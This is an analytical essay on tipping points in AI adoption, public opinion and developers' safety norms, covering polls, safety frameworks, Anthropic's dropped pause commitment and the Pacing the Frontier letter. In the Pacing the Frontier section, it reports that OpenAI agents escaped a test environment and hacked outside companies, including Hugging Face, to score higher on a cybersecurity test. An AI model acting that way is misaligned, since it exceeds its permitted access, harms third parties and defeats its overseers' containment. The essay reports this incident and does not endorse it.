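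Abrams and colleagues judged that smartphones had network feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold, and AI looks similar so far. Its lock-in may be weaker for individuals, who can easily switch chatbots, and stronger for companies that have reorganised their work around AI. National averages could still hide local thresholds. If each workplace tips at a different time, the national curve will be smooth, and the jumps would show up only in records from single organisations, such as Microsoft's. Without such evidence, AI adoption is best described as an important transition with some self-reinforcing feedback.

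### Norms about AI personhood

Widespread use may also change how people think AI systems should be treated. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defines personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns for practical reasons, whether or not the recipient is conscious. For example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and maritime law lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court might one day need similar powers over an AI agent that pays its own server costs and outlives its owner.

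How fast such a status could spread depends on the type of norm. Explicit norms, such as laws, change when a legislature votes. People learn implicit norms by watching what others do and disapprove of. These norms sometimes change quickly through self-reinforcing feedback, as when smoking in public became unacceptable well before comprehensive bans. Leibo and colleagues use the critical-mass model and the naming-game experiments to explain such changes, but add that implicit norms more often have a lot of inertia.

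Their use of tipping comes from research on conventions, not the climate framework, and does not imply any particular threshold for AI. A single threshold would also fit poorly with their view of personhood as a bundle. People may accept that someone can sue an AI agent long before they accept that it can own property, and each of these norms could have a different threshold or none.

A law may also come before the change in attitudes. American states legalised gay marriage at different times, and Leibo and colleagues cite research that used this timing to show that legalisation itself changed opinion. Smith and colleagues, in their criticism of the 2020 climate paper, expected attitudes to change first.

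### The Coxon resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic with a post accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Less than a week after Lichtenberg's article, TIME published Perrigo's (2026) account of the industry's growing alarm under the headline *The AI Tipping Point*, which uses the phrase as a figure of speech.

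One explanation is that a dispute about data centres had already primed the public. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. According to Lichtenberg, three polling and research organisations found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Sharma resigned during this shift. By the time Coxon resigned, two polls had each found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. In the threshold model, this priming would mean that more people had low thresholds for sharing a warning about AI, so a post much like the earlier ones could spread much further.

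The timing fits, but three resignations are too few to isolate the cause, and opponents of data centres often worry about electricity bills rather than extinction. Coxon's post had other advantages. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed it and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also already signed a July letter about pacing AI development.

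The second explanation is an availability cascade, a concept from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. When people keep hearing a view, it comes to seem more plausible to them, so more of them express it. Lichtenberg points out that the first post to cross some threshold of visibility may do so for trivial reasons, such as the timing of a platform's algorithm. The two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily when the public is already primed.

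A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so its size is not evidence of whether the warning is true. Suppose each person who examines a claim has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If ten people examine it independently and all endorse it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. But if only the first two examine it independently and the other eight copy them, the factor is (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25. A hundred million views may therefore add almost no evidence. Hubinger's endorsement is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost because he has information of his own, though he shares much of it with Coxon.

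### What the polls show

If the public tipped in September 2026, polls should show that opinion changed markedly then and stayed at the new level. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) collects surveys that used random samples. The table lists some of them with a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and a poll for The Economist from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

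| Poll of US adults | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew | 22–28 June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac | September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Politico | September | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds say at least "moderate" |
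| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The high September numbers do not show a rise from Pew's 52% in June, because the questions differ. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about a threat to human survival, and someone who thinks the threat unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned". Roser reads the resulting 73% as the share who believe there is such a risk, though the question asked only about concern.

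Pew's question allows the longest comparison. In November 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The 2021 version defined AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", so part of the change may come from the wording. The 2026 survey took place more than two months before Coxon resigned. Much of the public had therefore turned against AI before the supposed tipping point, which fits a gradual build-up better than a sudden break.

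Concern about AI appears to have risen further in September. YouGov described American concern as "rising quickly", and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Ipsos (2026) found record British anxiety about technology in general. YouGov recruits volunteers to its panels, a method Roser excludes because it can badly distort results. In his example, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Volunteer panels can still detect a trend if their biases stay constant.

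A figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, suggests instead that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, including two Seismic staff members, wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They acknowledged that some other polls suggested a decline in concern about AI's harms. A fall to 36% is hard to reconcile with their account and may reflect a change in the question asked. A decline before November 2025 would also not rule out a rise in 2026.

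It is less clear whether the September rise lasted. In the Ipsos poll a month after the resignation, Americans with strong feelings about AI were overwhelmingly negative. YouGov polling reported on 2 October in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) found that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the big AI companies. Both results show continued dislike, but neither measures a change since September. To test properly whether the rise lasted, pollsters would need to ask comparable samples the same question in August, late September and December.

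### From concern to action

Concern has not stopped people from using AI. In autumn 2026, half of Britons used it every week despite worries about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Americans' use of AI also kept growing as their opinion of it worsened.

People may also agree with a warning without being willing to campaign on it. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They then tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after prominent experts warned of it. These results predate the events of 2026, which may have made extinction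 a more effective theme.

In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Support was 58% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% among Trump voters. If the issue becomes more partisan, one side's enthusiasm could increase the other's resistance, which would make a cascade less likely.

The campaign against data centres comes closer to a tipping point than the alarm about extinction. Opinion moved from an even split to a clear majority against data centres within months, and opponents were still winning votes in November. The campaign could plausibly reinforce itself, since each blocked project shows other towns that they can win. But nobody has measured how many new campaigns each victory inspires, and the majority could shrink if developers offered residents cheaper electricity.

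## Safety norms among AI developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so changing developers' norms requires persuading far fewer people than changing public opinion does. Some people hope that a handful of developers or employees could tip the industry towards caution. They argue that safety policies could spread from firm to firm, or that employees who speak openly about the risks could make it easier for colleagues to do the same.

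Anthropic had the first version in mind when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This was the first frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will add as they become more capable. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies that would later become industry standards or shape the law.

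### How far safety frameworks have spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR still counted twelve in the December 2025 edition, and Williams and Freund gave the same total in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

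The Seoul pledge explains the rise from three to twelve companies with safety frameworks in seven months better than tipping does. All twelve were among the twenty companies that had made the pledge. Six of the other eight, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. If each framework prompted other companies to write their own, the nine new ones should have led to more over the following year. METR counted no more, so the loop gain was close to zero. Adoption stalled at 60% of the companies that had pledged, far above the 25% that was enough to tip groups in the naming game.

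The frameworks also differ in what they require. In March 2025, seven of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's development, and in December eight did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many commitments too vague to show what a company would do or whether it had complied. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. In a race to the top, companies would copy the leaders, and most scores would be close to 54%.

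Law has made part of the norm harder to reverse. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Its first requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Anthropic counts this law, and similar ones in New York and the European Union, among the successes of its policy. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, because a voluntary practice became a legal duty that rivals cannot simply drop. But SB 53 lets each developer describe its own thresholds, so it does more to preserve the practice of publishing than to preserve any particular safeguard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules up to June 2026, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law while the strictest had failed.

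Legal deadlines also seem to have prompted companies to improve their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. It still describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

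### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had arrived. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models,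 such as security against the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic kept part of the policy. Williams and Freund point out that it retained all its existing safeguards, promised regular public reports on risk, and committed to trying to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that other observers saw the change as a broken commitment and asked why anyone else should now make commitments.

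The reason the commitment did not last matters for judging whether the norm had tipped. If it had, other companies' behaviour and disapproval would have discouraged Anthropic from withdrawing. Seven other developers had conditions for halting development in their frameworks, but Anthropic evidently did not trust them to match its restraint. The most demanding part of the norm had lasted less than two and a half years at the company that introduced it. This is a short trial compared with the 30 to 40 years that the 2020 climate paper estimated for a change in norms, but it is evidence against persistence so far.

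Even under its old policy, Anthropic was not a committed minority in the strict sense, because a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if competitors didn't follow. For the most demanding safeguards, it now starts with weaker ones and adopts stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

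The starting point matters even when both policies depend on what rivals do. If two equally matched developers both follow the old rule, each starts strict, sees that the other is strict and stays strict. If both follow the new rule, each starts lax and waits for the other to become strict, so both stay lax. Two developers with the same willingness to cooperate can therefore end up both strict or both lax, depending on which rule they follow.

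Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The fuller frameworks of July 2026 suggest that companies had not generally weakened them by then, although a longer document can still contain weaker promises.

### The case for speaking out

Employees' willingness to speak out may be easier to tip than company policy. Ishual and Bagiński (2025) argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that many people who join AI companies to make them safer privately consider the AI race unacceptably dangerous. They urged those employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They also said readers should praise employees who did so and be sceptical of the motives of those who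 stayed silent.

The aim was common knowledge, meaning that people know what others think and know that others know it too. Ishual and Bagiński compared the situation to a stag hunt. Hunters do best if they all pursue a stag, but anyone who tries it alone goes hungry. Each therefore hunts rabbits unless confident that the others will join in. On this view, many employees already want to coordinate and need only assurance that others do too.

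Some replies support this account. One Anthropic employee wrote that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, which is a threshold in Granovetter's sense, but they saw no sign of such a coalition. Another commenter, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described companies where hardly anyone acts on their own beliefs and almost everyone watches what everyone else is watching.

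Several commenters objected. A safety researcher at one lab expected public statements to go unnoticed or to annoy senior colleagues, who might then see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. On this view, private persuasion would achieve more. Another researcher feared that early calls for a pause would use up political support that would be more valuable later, when there was better evidence of danger. A third commenter warned that once speaking out became the norm, peer pressure would push people into statements more extreme than their real views. This last objection is a problem for the proposal because insincere statements would not show what employees really think.

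Two commenters in the debate also informally estimated the numbers needed. One would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, had publicly called for every company to shut down, including their own. The other replied that even twelve respected people inside one lab could widen the range of views their colleagues felt able to express.

Company controls make it riskier for employees to speak out. From around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and a former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers looking for unflattering implications. But earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter against military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees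 sign open letter*. That letter may have made employees feel safer signing the next one, though nobody has measured such an effect.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of progress, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

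Reports of the number of signatories differ because people kept signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's total. Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed by the first evening, so if there was a cascade, most of it had happened by then, perhaps in private conversations that left no public record.

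The day after publication, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism as having reached a "historic tipping point", because founders and chief scientists at the leading companies now supported a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres. The phrase is a figure of speech, since Axios identified no threshold and had no evidence yet that the momentum would last.

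The article's timeline also suggests a simpler explanation than peer influence. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A shock like this can change many minds at once, even if nobody considers what their colleagues think.

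Signing was also less risky than the kind of protest Ishual and Bagiński had in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that both companies endorsed it. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 863 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected publicly that day. Even so, 267 of all the signatories, almost a quarter, were still reluctant to show their names and signed anonymously.

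The total is more than twenty times the 50 that the LessWrong commenter had thought unattainable. But the commenter was talking about employees asking for every company to shut down, while the letter's signers asked for tools that might one day slow the companies down. The comparison illustrates how quickly a moderate position can gain visible support, though the commenter may still be right about the stronger demand. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The letter probably achieved that narrower aim, since every employee could now see that rivals' chief scientists shared the concern.

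### Why shared concern may not be enough

Common knowledge solves a stag hunt, but it does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, where cutting corners always pays. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a developer that adopts a safety norm gains b times the share of other developers that adopt it, minus a cost c, and that one that does not adopt gets nothing. With b = 5 and c = 2:

payoff from adopting = 5 × share of others adopting − 2

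The payoff is zero when the share is 40%. Below this threshold, adopters lose and have a reason to drop out. Above it, every remaining developer gains by joining, so a committed group of slightly more than 40% could tip the rest.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every developer benefits from the others' caution, including those that take no precautions themselves. An adopter still gets 5 × share − 2, but a defector gets 5 × share, which is always 2 more. Each developer gets 3 if all adopt and nothing if all defect, so all would prefer universal adoption. But adopting is never the better choice for a single company, however many others adopt, so there is no threshold.

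Penalties change this result. The table shows how much better off a developer is by adopting. The last two columns show a prisoner's dilemma with a penalty for defectors. The penalty is a fixed fine of 3 in the first of these columns and a loss of 4 × share from adopters' disapproval in the second. All numbers are illustrative.

| Share of others adopting | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | With a fixed fine | With disapproval |
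|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| 25% | −0.75 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | −2 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 100% | +3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

A reliably enforced fine for not adopting a norm makes adoption worthwhile even for the first company, so no critical mass is needed. If companies face disapproval instead, the pressure grows with the number of adopters, which creates a tipping threshold at 50% adoption. Developers could therefore still tip towards a costly norm if customers, employees and other companies punished defectors heavily enough, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they do not yet do so.

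Different safety norms probably correspond to different columns. Publishing a framework costs little and can reassure governments and customers, so many companies will do it without much pressure. A company that paused for long could lose its lead. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise said that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

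Companies have an interest in blaming their rivals for their own speed, and the dilemma does not always prevent them from slowing down. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development on its own. A company may accept a short delay when its own systems are in danger, but it is much less likely to accept a long one to reduce a risk it shares with everyone else.

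The best reply to the objection is that the petition was an attempt to change the payoffs. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind everyone at the same time. A company gives up little by supporting such rules, because it does not have to slow down until its rivals do. Support for the petition could therefore spread among developers even if unilateral restraint could not. Support alone would not slow development, and a purely American rule would leave out Chinese developers. Williams and Freund had already argued in the spring that if Anthropic believes collective action is the main problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

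### After the letter

Political support came quickly but was limited. On 4 August, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules, as his office reported in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the public alarm in September, had signed the letter on its first day.

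Developers kept releasing new models while their warnings became stronger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as a major advance, about five weeks after the letter appeared.

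On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the agreement does little to change the incentives of a company that wants to move faster. Google and Meta did not sign, although their employees had supplied 253 of the first day's signatures on July's request to the US government. China and the United States did not sign either.
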